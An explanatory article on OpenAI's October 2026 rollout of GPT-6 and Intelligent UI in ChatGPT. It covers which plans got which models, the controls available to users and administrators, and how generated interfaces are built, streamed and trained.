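# GPT-6 and Intelligent UI in ChatGPT: the October 2026 release

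## What did OpenAI release on 7 and 8 October 2026?

On 7 October 2026, the American company OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 with Intelligent UI, an update to its chatbot, ChatGPT. Ordinary ChatGPT conversations now use a new language model, GPT-6. ChatGPT had replied mostly in paragraphs and lists, but it can now mix its writing with charts, maps, forms, buttons and small working tools such as a calculator. OpenAI calls this feature Intelligent UI. "UI" is short for user interface, the part of a program that a person sees and operates.

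The change reached many people who had not asked for it. OpenAI says more than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, up from the 1 billion it reported in early August (OpenAI, *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, 2026) and the "more than a billion" it reported in September (Friar, *The Work Now Within Reach*, 2026).

According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the update began rolling out worldwide on 7 October to the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans, and on 8 October to Free and Go, the two cheapest. In the second half of November, OpenAI was still telling paying customers on its help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* that GPT-6 might not have reached their accounts yet.

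GPT-6 can also now start replying while it is still reasoning or using a tool such as web search, then add what it finds without a second prompt from the user. This is called interleaved thinking.

### From text to a generated interface

A language model produces text a fragment at a time. The chat app turns a few simple marks in that text into headings, bold type, links and bulleted lists. For most of ChatGPT's history, answers had little layout beyond these.

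OpenAI's August post includes an example in which a user in San Francisco asks whether they can cycle from the Mission district to Ocean Beach after work without getting soaked. The older model, GPT-5.5 Instant, gives a bulleted list covering rain, wind and temperature, then a caveat about coastal mist and advice about a windbreaker. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol says in a few sentences that the user will stay dry but should expect a headwind, and adds a weather widget, a small forecast panel. OpenAI judged the second answer better because it addressed the question first and left out what the user didn't need. Apart from the widget, both answers consist of text.

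Intelligent UI is OpenAI's version of generative UI, a technique in which a model produces the interface of an answer as well as its content. The model's output describes elements such as diagrams, tabs or sliders, and the app draws them on the screen.

OpenAI showed reporters some examples on the day of the release. *With GPT-6, ChatGPT's responses are much more visually appealing and interactive* (Wheatley, 2026), an article on the technology site SiliconANGLE, describes one in which someone asks how to put together a seven-speed bicycle. ChatGPT answers with a breakdown of the bicycle, a picture of each main part, and a button that opens more detail about the parts. The pictures make the parts much easier to identify for someone who doesn't know what a derailleur is, though a text answer could contain the same facts.

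The other example was a plan for a lamb roast, with a picture of each dish and a recipe that recalculates the ingredient quantities when the user changes the number of guests. The recipe is therefore closer to a small program than to an illustrated page, unlike the bicycle diagram, which only presents information.

*GPT-6向所有用户开放，ChatGPT交互升级* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site DoNews, lists more of OpenAI's examples of both kinds: a road-trip plan that maps the stops and marks the ones worth a detour, a recipe beside a cooking timetable, a savings calculator, a tool for splitting a restaurant bill, and demonstrations that let learners change an input and see the result change. According to the report, these features mean users switch less between the conversation and other apps.

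GPT-6 selects the format of an answer without being asked, drawing on a library of ready-made parts. OpenAI says the model still uses plain text where that works best. Wheatley reports that basic questions still usually get the old kind of answer, but users can ask ChatGPT to redo it in a more interactive form.

At the briefing, Aarush Selvan, a product manager at OpenAI, said that ChatGPT has been mainly a text product, but that for everyday tasks such as planning a trip, following a recipe or learning something, "the most helpful answers aren't just text." He particularly emphasized making complex topics easier to learn. According to 杨, chief executive Sam Altman wrote on social media that he had waited a long time for the update and did not want to go back to the old Chat. OpenAI has an interest in promoting its product, and whether people learn more from such answers needs to be tested.

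Google launched something similar to Intelligent UI with its Gemini 3 model in November 2025, and ChatGPT already had several interactive features before October. In August and September OpenAI added restaurant listings with bookable times (10 August), quizzes that users answer inside the conversation (14 August) and flashcards that flip when tapped (22 September). On 21 August it announced that interactive content on the web would begin to appear while ChatGPT was still creating it, so the model was evidently generating some such content well before GPT-6 arrived in Chat. Most of the earlier features served one purpose each, whereas Intelligent UI covers whatever the user asks about and is part of how ChatGPT normally answers.

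In August OpenAI promoted answers with tighter formatting and less clutter, but two months later it promoted answers with maps and sliders. The two aims are compatible if the model is good at choosing the right format for each question, which is harder to demonstrate at a press briefing than a diagram of a bicycle. For example, a rider who wants to know about rain needs one sentence, and a bar chart of hourly precipitation would be worse.

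### ChatGPT's plans and its three parts

OpenAI offers ChatGPT in a Free plan and several paid ones. Go allows more messages, uploads and images than Free and may show ads, according to OpenAI's *Pricing* page in June. Plus adds more advanced reasoning. Pro is for heavy individual use and has had three tiers since the end of September, costing $100, $200 and $500 a month. Business is sold to teams by the seat. Enterprise is for larger organisations, whose administrators can decide which models their staff may use. Edu is for universities and schools, and OpenAI did not list it among the plans in its note of 7 October.

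The product has three parts, which OpenAI combined in a single desktop app on 9 July 2026. Chat is for questions and conversation. Work is an agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps with limited supervision. A user can give it a research job or a set of files, and it produces a finished report, spreadsheet or presentation, stopping for approval of important actions. Codex is for software development. According to Axios' *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model* (2026), people who don't want to write software with AI don't need Codex.

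The October release applied only to Chat. GPT-6 had already been in use elsewhere in ChatGPT for more than a month.

### How GPT-6 reached ordinary conversations

The model names follow a scheme that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5.6 in June 2026. Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Previews GPT-5.6 Sol And New Model Family* explained that the number gives the generation and the word after it gives the level of capability. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) described Sol as the flagship, Terra as a balanced model for everyday work, and Luna as the fast and affordable one. OpenAI added another name, Astra, with GPT-6 for the level above Sol.

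OpenAI released the three GPT-5.6 models in ChatGPT and Codex on 9 July, after a preview for selected partners, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 models are here, with a trio of options* (2026). Only paying customers got Sol. Free users got access in August, when OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Luna the default model for the Free and Go plans and then removed the cap on text chats for both, subject to safeguards against abuse. Limits on file uploads, images and other tools remained. Free users also got a Think button, which gives the model more time on harder questions.

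The August change improved what people could get for free, at least on OpenAI's figures. In OpenAI's tests on financial, medical and legal questions, GPT-5.6 Luna gave about 62% fewer answers with factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant, and GPT-5.6 Sol gave 68% fewer. GPT-6 replaced these models in October, when they had been the standard in Chat for only two months.

GPT-6 first appeared on 3 September, as Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called it a "generational leap" and said he personally believed the company had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can match people across most intellectual work. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. Astra came just over a year after the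 first GPT-5 models, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*.

Few people could use Astra in ordinary chats. OpenAI first gave access to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paid plans within days. Plus subscribers later got Astra only in Work and Codex. Notebookcheck, a technology site, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was still their top option in Chat and that using Astra there required a Pro plan.

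The lighter GPT-6 models also came to Work and Codex first. On 22 September OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna there and said they were separate from the models in Chat. A week later it began rolling out GPT-6.1 Sol in Work and Codex, an improved version for coding, operating a computer and professional tasks. GPT-6 became the everyday model in Chat only after that.

| Date in 2026 | Chat | Work and Codex |
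|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 models open | GPT-5.6 models open; Work itself launches |
| 6 August | GPT-5.6 Luna for Free and Go; revised GPT-5.6 Sol for Plus and Pro | No change |
| From 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, but not for Plus, Go or Free | GPT-6 Astra begins to arrive |
| 22 September | No change | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| 29 September | No change | GPT-6.1 Sol begins to arrive |
| 7–8 October | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, with Intelligent UI | No change |

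GPT-6 had launched before 7 October. Developers and office workers had been using the model family for weeks, and Pro subscribers could already talk to Astra. In October, GPT-6 became the standard model for people who open ChatGPT and type a question, who make up most of its users. By version number, the Sol they got was slightly older than the one that had started to arrive in Work the week before.

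OpenAI had handled Chat separately from Work and Codex for some time. The August version of GPT-5.6 Sol was tuned for everyday conversation, so OpenAI kept it out of Work and Codex. The name "GPT-5.6 Sol" could therefore refer to somewhat different models in different parts of ChatGPT, and a test result from Codex did not necessarily apply to Chat. It seems sensible to treat test results for GPT-6 Sol with the same caution.

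### What stayed the same

The October release did not change the models behind Work and Codex, so people who used ChatGPT only to write software would have noticed no difference on 7 October.

In Chat, paying users can set how much the model reasons before and during an answer. The levels are Instant, Medium, High, Extra High and Pro (also the name of a subscription), though not every plan includes all of them. Intelligent UI works at every level except Pro, which stayed on GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model in Chat.

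The older models remained available. GPT-6 replaced the menu entry "Latest", and users who had deliberately chosen GPT-5.6 Sol kept it.

OpenAI has continued to handle model releases for Chat separately from those for Work and Codex. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol for Work and Codex, and told users that the choice of models in Chat had not changed.

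## Which ChatGPT plans got which model, and can Intelligent UI be turned off?

The model behind an ordinary ChatGPT answer now depends on the user's plan. According to OpenAI's release notes, Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise get GPT-6 Sol, while Free and Go get the lighter GPT-6 Luna. All six plans were to get Intelligent UI. Users can reduce the visuals on the web, but OpenAI offers no setting that restores text-only answers.

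The dates and models in this table come from those release notes, and the thinking levels come from OpenAI's help article on models.

| Plan | Start in Chat (2026) | Model | Thinking levels | Intelligent UI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 8 October | GPT-6 Luna (help pages still name GPT-5.6 Luna) | Instant, plus a Think button | Yes |
| Go | 8 October | GPT-6 Luna (help pages still name GPT-5.6 Luna) | Instant, plus a Think button | Yes |
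| Plus | 7 October | GPT-6 Sol | Instant, Medium, High | Yes |
| Pro | 7 October | GPT-6 Sol; GPT-6 Astra at the Pro level | Instant, Medium, High, Extra High, Pro | Yes, except at the Pro level |
| Business | 7 October | GPT-6 Sol; GPT-6 Astra at the Pro level | Instant, Medium, High, Extra High, Pro | Yes, except at the Pro level |
| Enterprise | 7 October, if administrators allow it | GPT-6 Sol; GPT-6 Astra at the Pro level | Instant, Medium, High, Extra High, Pro | Yes, except at the Pro level |
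| Edu | No date given | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

These are the rollout's start dates. Digital Matters' workplace guide, *GPT-6 and Intelligent UI in ChatGPT* (2026), described everyone who uses Chat as being on a GPT-6 model by 10 October. That was probably premature, because at the end of October OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* still told Business customers that GPT-6 might not have reached their workspace, the shared account through which an organisation's staff use ChatGPT.

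OpenAI's documentation does not make clear whether Edu workspaces have GPT-6 in Chat. The 7 October entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* concerns only "eligible Enterprise workspaces", and the passage on GPT-6 in Chat in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits* also covers only Enterprise. OpenAI listed Edu by name when it released GPT-6.1 Sol in September and GPT-6.1 Terra in late October, both for Work and Codex. The omission may therefore well be deliberate, although OpenAI has not announced that Edu is excluded. University administrators can check in the admin console which models an individual member can use.

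### What the thinking levels change

For paying users, the model menu shows "GPT-6", without the word Sol, and a slider for the thinking level. The levels from Instant to Extra High all use GPT-6 Sol and differ only in the amount of reasoning. Instant gives fast replies to everyday questions, Medium is the standard amount of thinking, High is extended thinking, and Extra High is the most that GPT-6 Sol offers.

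Moving the slider to Pro also switches the model to GPT-6 Pro, a version of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI recommends for difficult tasks that take longer. Intelligent UI doesn't work with GPT-6 Pro, so a subscriber who pays $100 a month or more and chooses the most capable model gets a plainer answer than someone on the Free plan. OpenAI does not explain the exclusion in its release notes.

Plus subscribers get neither Extra High nor Pro, so they get somewhat less reasoning on hard questions. They still get all of Intelligent UI, which works the same way at the three levels they have.

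The Pro level also has tight limits. OpenAI says a Standard seat on the Business plan includes 15 Pro messages a month and a Premium seat includes 50 a week, and that messages to the older GPT-5.6 Sol Pro count towards the same total. On the $100 Pro plan, GPT-6 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro also share one weekly allowance. When users on the $200 plan run out of their GPT-6 Pro allowance, ChatGPT automatically switches them to GPT-5.6 at Medium. Since Intelligent UI requires GPT-6, their answers should then come without it unless they choose GPT-6 at a lower level from the menu.

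The Medium, High and Extra High settings on the slider also have usage limits, and when a user reaches one, ChatGPT may switch to another available model. If that model is from an older generation, new answers in the same conversation would presumably no longer include the interactive elements.

Instant works differently across plans. On Business, ChatGPT can add reasoning by itself while the menu still shows Instant, which can use up the person's reasoning allowance. A setting called Higher intelligence controls this. In Enterprise and Edu workspaces, Instant no longer moves up to a higher level automatically, except in those with a special set-up for medical questions.

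Users who had left the menu on "Latest" kept their thinking level when OpenAI moved them to GPT-6, so someone using GPT-5.6 at High was switched to GPT-6 at High. Some Enterprise customers may still see the old menu until they get the new controls.

### Which Luna do Free and Go users have?

OpenAI's pages are inconsistent about which model Free and Go users received. The release notes name GPT-6 Luna, and Digital Matters found the same division of models between plans in OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 and Intelligent UI for everyone*. But on 31 October, OpenAI's help article on models still said these users received GPT-5.6 Luna, the previous generation. By 21 November, OpenAI had added a passage on newer models to the article without changing that wording.

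The disagreement extends to whether Free and Go users have Intelligent UI. According to the help article, the feature works only with GPT-6, so they shouldn't have it if they were still on GPT-5.6 Luna.

One explanation is that the help article contains old text. In late November it still described GPT-5.6 Luna as "becoming the default model for Free and Go users", a change OpenAI had announced on 6 August. Its list of plans with GPT-6 Pro includes the $100 and $200 versions of the Pro plan but not the newer $500 version. OpenAI seems to add new passages to the article without always revising the old ones.

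However, some of the wording does not look like a leftover from August. In a passage it must have written for the GPT-6 release, OpenAI says that GPT-6 is becoming the default for eligible Pro, Plus, Enterprise and Business users, while Free and Go users receive GPT-5.6 Luna. The rollout to Free and Go may have been slower than planned, or may have reached only some of those users.

Later pages don't settle the matter. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* still lists GPT-5.6 Luna as the model for Free users in a copy from 2 December, made only 13 hours after OpenAI updated the page. The entries for 10 to 13 November in *Mga note ng pag-release*, the Filipino version of OpenAI's product notes, don't mention the text model on Free or Go. But Tom's Guide told free users on 8 October, in the headline of *ChatGPT can now give you interactive answers*, that they would get the feature that day. That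 launch-day story probably relies on OpenAI's schedule, so it adds little independent confirmation.

Free users probably got GPT-6 Luna. The release note is a dated statement about this release, it matches the announcement, and OpenAI had left it unchanged at the end of October. But the Free Tier FAQ is almost two months newer, and OpenAI would normally say there if it had moved free users to a new generation of model.

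Free users cannot easily check which model answered them, because OpenAI does not let them pick a Luna model from a menu. A working calculator or a set of tabs in an answer suggests that GPT-6 produced it but doesn't prove it, since ChatGPT already had some interactive features before October. Anyone who tested free ChatGPT in the autumn of 2026 may therefore be wrong about which model they tested.

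The Think button has the same problem, because it runs on GPT-5.6 Luna, according to the help article. OpenAI did not mention the button in its October note, so it is unclear whether users who press Think also lose Intelligent UI.

### How users can reduce the visuals

On the web, users can turn off "Layout and visuals" in Settings. OpenAI says this will reduce visual elements, but some may still appear, and the setting does not bring back what OpenAI calls a "classic or text-only mode".

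OpenAI describes the switch only for the web version, and it does not say whether turning the option off there also affects answers in the phone apps.

Paying users have a more thorough option, although OpenAI does not present it as a way to turn off Intelligent UI. If they select GPT-5.6 Sol in the menu or choose the Pro level, they should get answers without it. However, GPT-5.6 Sol is an older model, and Pro has a small message allowance and longer waits. Features that predate the release, such as flashcards, don't depend on GPT-6 and would remain.

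Free and Go users can't do this because neither plan includes GPT-5.6 Sol or the Pro level. The Layout and visuals switch is the only control OpenAI documents for them.

Access to Intelligent UI also depends on the app, even for users on the same plan and model. It works on the web and in what OpenAI calls "supported updated apps", and OpenAI tells phone users to install the latest version. The older ChatGPT desktop apps for macOS and Windows do not support it, so OpenAI directs their users to the web.

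Intelligent UI has no separate usage quota, but the existing limits on messages and tools still apply.

### What administrators can control

OpenAI told Enterprise administrators that GPT-6 in Chat follows each workspace's existing setting for GPT-6 Sol. If a workspace already allowed GPT-6 Sol, its members could receive the new model and Intelligent UI as the rollout reached them. The October release included no new preview period for administrators to try the model before their staff did.

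OpenAI had been more cautious with GPT-6 Astra, which was off by default in Enterprise and Edu workspaces at launch. An owner had to enable it for the whole workspace or for particular roles (groups of members with the same permissions). Astra still has a separate control, so an organisation can allow GPT-6 Sol in Chat and block the Pro level.

Administrators who don't want Intelligent UI can turn off access to GPT-6 Sol, but this removes the model along with the interface. It may well remove the model from Work and Codex too, because GPT-6 Sol was available there before it came to Chat, and OpenAI refers to one existing setting for it. Administrators may want to check this before turning off access.

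Intelligent UI does not appear to have a dedicated administrator switch. Digital Matters looked for one in the first days after the release and found none. In late November, OpenAI's guide for administrators still described none and referred them to the Layout and visuals setting, which each member changes individually on the web. An organisation that wants plain answers for everyone can ask its staff to turn that setting off, but OpenAI documents no way for administrators to do it for them.

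A member's access depends on all of their roles, so it can be hard to predict. For example, one role that allows Astra can keep it available even when another role turns it off. The lookup tool in the admin console shows a member's actual access and the settings behind it, but does not change them.

The lack of a quota also matters less to some large customers than to individuals, because certain Enterprise agreements charge by the token (the small unit of text a model reads and writes), even for Instant messages. Under these agreements, an answer with a diagram and several tabs will cost more than a paragraph if it uses more tokens. OpenAI's guide gives no figures for this.

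### What has changed in Chat since October

OpenAI has released several models since the launch without changing the main choices in Chat. It released GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October and two GPT-6.2 models in November, all only in Work and Codex. Both GPT-6.2 models were off by default in Enterprise and Edu workspaces. GPT-6.1 Sol was still unavailable in Chat in late November, so Plus subscribers had newer models elsewhere in ChatGPT than in Chat.

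On 16 October OpenAI began rolling out a faster GPT-6 Pro in Chat that uses plugins and other tools better. It can also set several agents to work on different parts of a task at once, and the user can follow their progress in the conversation and open each finished part. This makes the Pro level more like Work, where people hand over long tasks, and may partly make up for its lack of Intelligent UI.

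OpenAI announced on 10 November that it would retire two older versions of ChatGPT's voice feature, Advanced Voice and Standard Voice, on 11 December. OpenAI says nearly everyone who talks to ChatGPT already uses their replacement, GPT-Live. Live video and screen sharing, however, will stay on Advanced Voice until GPT-Live supports them.

The latest change is a new look for the phone app, built around OpenAI's personal agents. *How to access the redesigned ChatGPT app* (Washenko, 2026), published on the technology site Engadget on 5 December, reports that users turn the new design on with a switch. OpenAI introduced the agents, which it calls dots, at the end of September to work on a user's goals between conversations.

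## How does ChatGPT build an interactive answer?

GPT-6 writes a description of an interface, and the ChatGPT app draws it. The model chooses a format, picks parts from OpenAI's library, arranges them, and fills in the words, numbers and formulas. A compiler, a program that translates instructions from one form into another, displays the result while the model is still writing.

OpenAI has described these steps only in outline and has not published the format GPT-6 uses for its descriptions. But other developers have published similar systems, which give a good idea of the problems such a design has to solve.

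### Choosing between text and an interface

In its release note, OpenAI gives side-by-side comparisons, diagrams, calculators, bill splitters and games as examples of answers that go beyond text.

Most of these would work better than a paragraph. A comparison of three phones has rows and columns, which are hard to see in prose. A bill splitter is useful because the inputs change whenever somebody orders another drink.

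Other questions are harder to judge. *Automating the Application of HCI Principles* (Conklin, Capra and North, 2026), a workshop paper on human-computer interaction (HCI), proposes a rule that would help with them: show only the controls that the conversation has so far given a reason for, and add a new one when the user first expresses a need for it. Under this rule, someone who asks how long to roast a 2 kg joint gets a time. If they then say they aren't sure how many people are coming, they get a control for the number of guests. The paper does not test the rule in an experiment.

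OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 to recognise when interaction helps. Developers of similar systems sometimes put rules for this in the model's instructions, such as telling it to answer simple questions in plain text. Written rules are easy to read and change, but training can cover situations that nobody thought to write down. Trained behaviour is harder to inspect, though, and correcting it may take more training.

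An answer that wrongly uses text is also easier to fix than one that wrongly uses a visual. If ChatGPT gives text where a calculator would help, the user can ask for the calculator, as Wheatley reports. If it gives a chart where one sentence would do, the user has already waited for the chart and now has to find the answer in it. This seems a good reason to choose text when in doubt, although OpenAI has not said which GPT-6 tends to choose.

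Personal preferences may also affect the layout. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT*, an index of help articles, users can adjust the formatting, warmth, enthusiasm and emoji use of answers. Two people who ask the same question might therefore get different layouts.

### Choosing and arranging the components

A component is a ready-made interface part, such as a chart, a tab or a slider. To put a button in an answer, the model writes the component's name and a label. The app already contains the code that draws the button and makes it respond to a tap.

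OpenAI has not published the list of components GPT-6 can use, but it offers a public library to outside developers who build apps that run inside ChatGPT. That library contains buttons, cards, input controls and basic layout pieces, all styled to match the rest of ChatGPT, according to OpenAI. GPT-6 may use different components, but any library for this purpose would need most of the same kinds.

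Wheatley reports that the GPT-6 models "were pretrained on" the library. Pretraining usually means the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large collection of text and other data, but OpenAI may have used the word more loosely at its briefing. Either way, the wording implies that GPT-6 learned the components during training and doesn't need a full description of them each time it answers.

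Some other systems describe their components in the prompt instead. OpenUI, a framework that OpenAI did not make, includes a tool that generates these instructions. A developer can then add a component without retraining the model, but the model has more text to process. Conklin and colleagues similarly argue that a team can revise design rules in a text file within hours, while updating a model takes months. OpenAI could combine the approaches by training GPT-6 on the standard components and describing new ones in its instructions.

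OpenUI also uses a fixed library of components. Lynx's *OpenUI*, a guide for developers who use the Lynx app framework, explains that the model writes expressions such as `Card(...)` and `Button(...)`, not executable code. The app draws only the components it recognises. The OpenUI project also defines the inputs each component accepts, so a check can catch a chart that receives words instead of numbers before anyone sees it.

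Conklin and colleagues want to use such checks to enforce good design. The system would reject a button that doesn't look pressable or an editable field that doesn't look editable. They would also require every component to pass automated accessibility tests, including tests of colour contrast, text descriptions of images and keyboard access. With a shared library, a developer can fix a button with poor contrast once and improve every later answer that uses it.

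However, these checks mostly apply to individual components. An accessible chart may still show the wrong comparison, and good components may together make a confusing page. The model still has to decide what goes first, what goes behind a tab and what to leave out.

A model that uses a fixed library is also more limited in what it can make than one that writes a whole web page as code. OpenAI's list includes games, and most games need more than the tabs, sliders and number fields that are enough for a bill splitter. OpenAI's library may therefore include more specialised parts, or GPT-6 may write some code itself. Without a list of the library's components, outsiders can't tell which.

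### How large might the library be?

In August 2026, the news outlet RuntimeWire reported finding an unreleased interface system with 467 types of "Learning Block". That count is the only public figure that might indicate the size of OpenAI's library, but RuntimeWire cautioned that it had not established a link between the system and GPT-6.

Judging by their name, the 467 Learning Blocks could also be a larger collection of ChatGPT's earlier interactive lessons, if each block covers one topic. ChatGPT had offered these lessons since March, according to Devicebase's *Interactive learning for math and science* (2026), a copy of one of OpenAI's update notes. A user who asked about one of more than 70 topics, such as the Pythagorean theorem, the ideal gas law or the lens equation, could get a module with adjustable variables and a graph that changed with them.

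In that case we could learn little about Intelligent UI from the number, because a general component library can be much smaller. One slider can set the temperature of a gas, the focal length of a lens or the number of people at lunch. With separate modules for each subject, OpenAI has to build something new for every topic, whereas the model can combine general components itself.

### A Sunday roast for six or eight

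OpenAI demonstrated a lamb roast recipe that recalculates for the number of guests. As a similar example, suppose a user asks for a Sunday roast for six and adds that two more people might come. The recipe uses 300 g of beef a person. The notation below is illustrative and is not OpenAI's format.

```
ILLUSTRATION ONLY - NOT OPENAI'S FORMAT

guests  = State(6)
page    = Column(heading, control, meat, oven)
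heading = Text("Sunday roast")
control = Stepper("Guests", guests)
meat    = Row("Beef", beef, "kg")
beef    = guests * 0.3
oven    = Row("Roasting time", minutes, "min")
minutes = beef / 0.5 * 20 + 20
```

`Column`, `Text`, `Stepper` and `Row` are components. A stepper is a number with plus and minus buttons. `guests` is the state, the data an interactive element stores, and it starts at 6. The lines for `beef` and `minutes` are formulas. The `minutes` formula uses a common rule of thumb for roast beef: 20 minutes per 500 g, plus 20 minutes.

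Six guests need 6 × 0.3 = 1.8 kg of beef, which takes 92 minutes to roast. If the user presses plus twice, the app changes `guests` to 8 and recalculates everything that depends on it. The beef rises to 2.4 kg and the roasting time to 116 minutes, so the joint has to go in the oven 24 minutes earlier to keep lunch at the same time.

In a design like this, the model writes the formula once, and the app can then apply it to any number of guests immediately without using the model again. With a text recipe, the user would have to type "make it eight" and wait for the model to rewrite the quantities, and the model might change the recipe in the process. Conklin and colleagues cite an old principle of interface design that actions should be quick, small and reversible. The stepper fits this principle, since the user can press minus twice if the two extra guests cancel.

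The links between the parts are probably the hardest thing for the model to write. It has to work out which quantities depend on the number of guests and how. The amount of beef increases in proportion, the roasting time increases more slowly, and the oven temperature stays the same. An incorrect formula, such as one that doubles the temperature for twelve guests, would still run normally.

Numbers in ordinary prose can also become wrong when the user changes an input. Suppose the model adds the sentence "Ask the butcher for a 1.8 kg joint" below the stepper. When the user sets the stepper to 8, the row changes to 2.4 kg, but the sentence still has 1.8 kg. The model has to link the number in the sentence to the same formula or leave it out.

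Some changes still need the model. If one guest turns out to be vegetarian, the recipe needs a new dish, which none of the formulas above can produce. The user can tell ChatGPT in the conversation. A button could also do this, since OpenAI says interfaces in third-party ChatGPT apps can send a follow-up message to the conversation. The button that opens more detail in OpenAI's bicycle demonstration could work this way, or it could reveal text that the model has already written.

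### Why an interface is harder to stream than text

Streaming means showing an answer piece by piece as the model generates it. This works well with text because people read from beginning to end, and half a paragraph usually makes sense. Formatting causes only small problems, such as the mark that starts bold type, which the app may receive some time before the mark that ends it.

An app often can't use an interface that has only partly arrived. Many programs store structured information in JSON, a format that puts each part inside a pair of brackets, often with more pairs inside. The outermost bracket doesn't close until the end, so a standard JSON reader reports an error if it gets the text before then. An app that waited for the last bracket would show nothing for several seconds and then the whole page at once.

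The parts of an interface also depend on each other, and the model may refer to a part before writing it. In the roast example, the line for the meat refers to `beef` before the formula for `beef` exists, and the second line refers to four parts not yet written. A strict program would stop there and report that they are missing.

If a picture arrives late and pushes everything below it down the screen, the user may lose their place or tap the wrong button. Text mostly avoids this because new words appear at the end.

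Finally, people can start using an interface before it is complete. The guest control may appear while the model is still writing the roasting time, and the host might change the number from 6 to 8 right away. The parts that arrive later then need to use 8, even though the model began writing when the number was 6. Interleaved thinking may make this harder, because GPT-6 can find something new and extend an answer that the user is already using.

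### How the compiler deals with unfinished interfaces

OpenAI combines a compiler that works on incomplete descriptions with native components, which the ChatGPT app draws with its own code. OpenAI has not published the compiler's details, but OpenUI works on the same general principle. OpenUI's language puts one expression on each line, and Lynx says its software reads the model's output piece by piece, matches each expression to a component and draws it.

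The illustration above also uses one expression a line, so an app could display the roast planner in stages:

| Latest line received | What the app can show |
|---|---|
| `page` | An empty column with room for four parts |
| `heading` | The title, "Sunday roast" |
| `control` | A working guest control, set to 6 |
| `meat` | The word "Beef" and a placeholder for the weight |
| `beef` | 1.8 kg in place of the placeholder |
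| `oven` | The words "Roasting time" and another placeholder |
| `minutes` | 92 minutes, which completes the planner |

The compiler can treat missing parts as late instead of as errors. It can leave a gap for `beef` and fill it when the formula arrives. If a part is still missing when the model has finished, it counts as an error, and the app can leave that part out or show a message. Writing the overall layout early therefore helps, because the app can reserve space before it has the contents.

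This notation also lets the host press plus before the answer has finished arriving, because the formulas refer to `guests` rather than the number 6. If the control is already at 8 when the beef formula arrives, the app immediately shows 2.4 kg.

Native components make this easier because each can be designed to display sensibly before it is complete. A chart's developer can decide in advance how it looks with no data, half its data and all of it. The model then doesn't have to describe loading screens or how a slider moves, so it has less to write and fewer chances to make mistakes.

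A compact description also helps, because the model can write only a limited number of tokens per second. The OpenUI project's own measurements show its language using up to 67% fewer tokens than equivalent JSON. At the full 67%, a 900-token description would shrink to about 300 tokens and take about a third of the time to write. OpenAI has published no comparable figure.

The disadvantage of native components is that the app must already contain them. A phone app from before October can't draw a component that OpenAI added in October. This would explain why OpenAI tells phone users to update and sends people with the older desktop apps to the web, where the browser loads the current version. Outside developers face the same problem, and OpenAI advises them to check whether each feature, such as a pop-up window, is available and to provide a fallback where practical.

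### How did OpenAI train GPT-6 to design interfaces?

OpenAI says GPT-6 learned how to lay out an answer, how to use visuals, and when to make something interactive. The company lists clarity, usefulness and completeness as the criteria for judging the model's interfaces.

OpenAI has not disclosed whether the graders were people, other models or both. It also has not disclosed the reward method, meaning how the graders' judgements changed the model's behaviour.

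The choice of grader matters because the three criteria need different kinds of evidence. In the roast example, a grader could assess clarity from a screenshot and completeness by looking for missing items, such as a roasting time. Usefulness is harder to assess because a screenshot with the control at 6 looks the same whether or not the formula works, so the grader has to change the number and see what happens.

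There is a published example of partly automatic training. Conklin and colleagues mention UICoder, an earlier research system that uses two sources of feedback. A compiler checks whether the interface code works at all, and a vision-language model, which handles images as well as text, assesses how the result looks. The interface model then learns from its own better attempts. OpenAI may have used something similar, but nothing it has published confirms this. (UICoder's compiler is a tool for checking code during training, whereas OpenAI's displays answers to users.)

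Automatic feedback works best for faults that a machine can detect, such as code that fails, text that overlaps or a button with no label. Designers have long struggled to judge whether an interface helps the people who use it. Conklin and colleagues point out that it is hard to show that even a human-designed interface is good. User studies and expert reviews are slow and expensive, and they often don't show how easy an interface is to learn or to use over the long term.

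Training of this kind could also teach the model to add pictures and controls where a sentence would be better, if graders tend to give higher marks to answers that have them. A good test set would need plenty of questions whose best answer is plain text. OpenAI hasn't said how many of its training questions were like this.

Accuracy is not one of the three criteria. A grader could find a planner clear and complete without checking whether 300 g of beef per person is sensible. However, a useful recipe presumably needs correct quantities, and OpenAI may well have tested accuracy separately.

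### What happens to the state?

If the roast planner stores the number of guests only in the open page, reloading the page resets it to 6. Similarly, a checklist can keep its ticks through a reload only if the app saves them elsewhere, for example with the conversation in the user's account.

OpenAI says on its help page about GPT-6 models that changes to one conversation's appearance don't affect the user's other chats. That statement doesn't mention stored values, such as the number of guests. But the number of guests belongs to one answer in one conversation, so it would be surprising if a planner in another chat used it.

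GPT-6 can use the control's current setting only if the app sends it. Suppose the user sets the control to 8 and then types "how many potatoes do I need?" If the app doesn't send the new number with the question, the model may answer for 6, since that is the only number in the text of the conversation. OpenAI does not say on the same help page whether the app sends it.

OpenAI has built similar functions elsewhere, so the lack of one would not be the obstacle. Its documentation for third-party apps includes a way to save a widget's state. ChatGPT goes further with the flashcards added in September, which it saves automatically to the user's library. Users can open them again weeks later or ask ChatGPT to bring them back.

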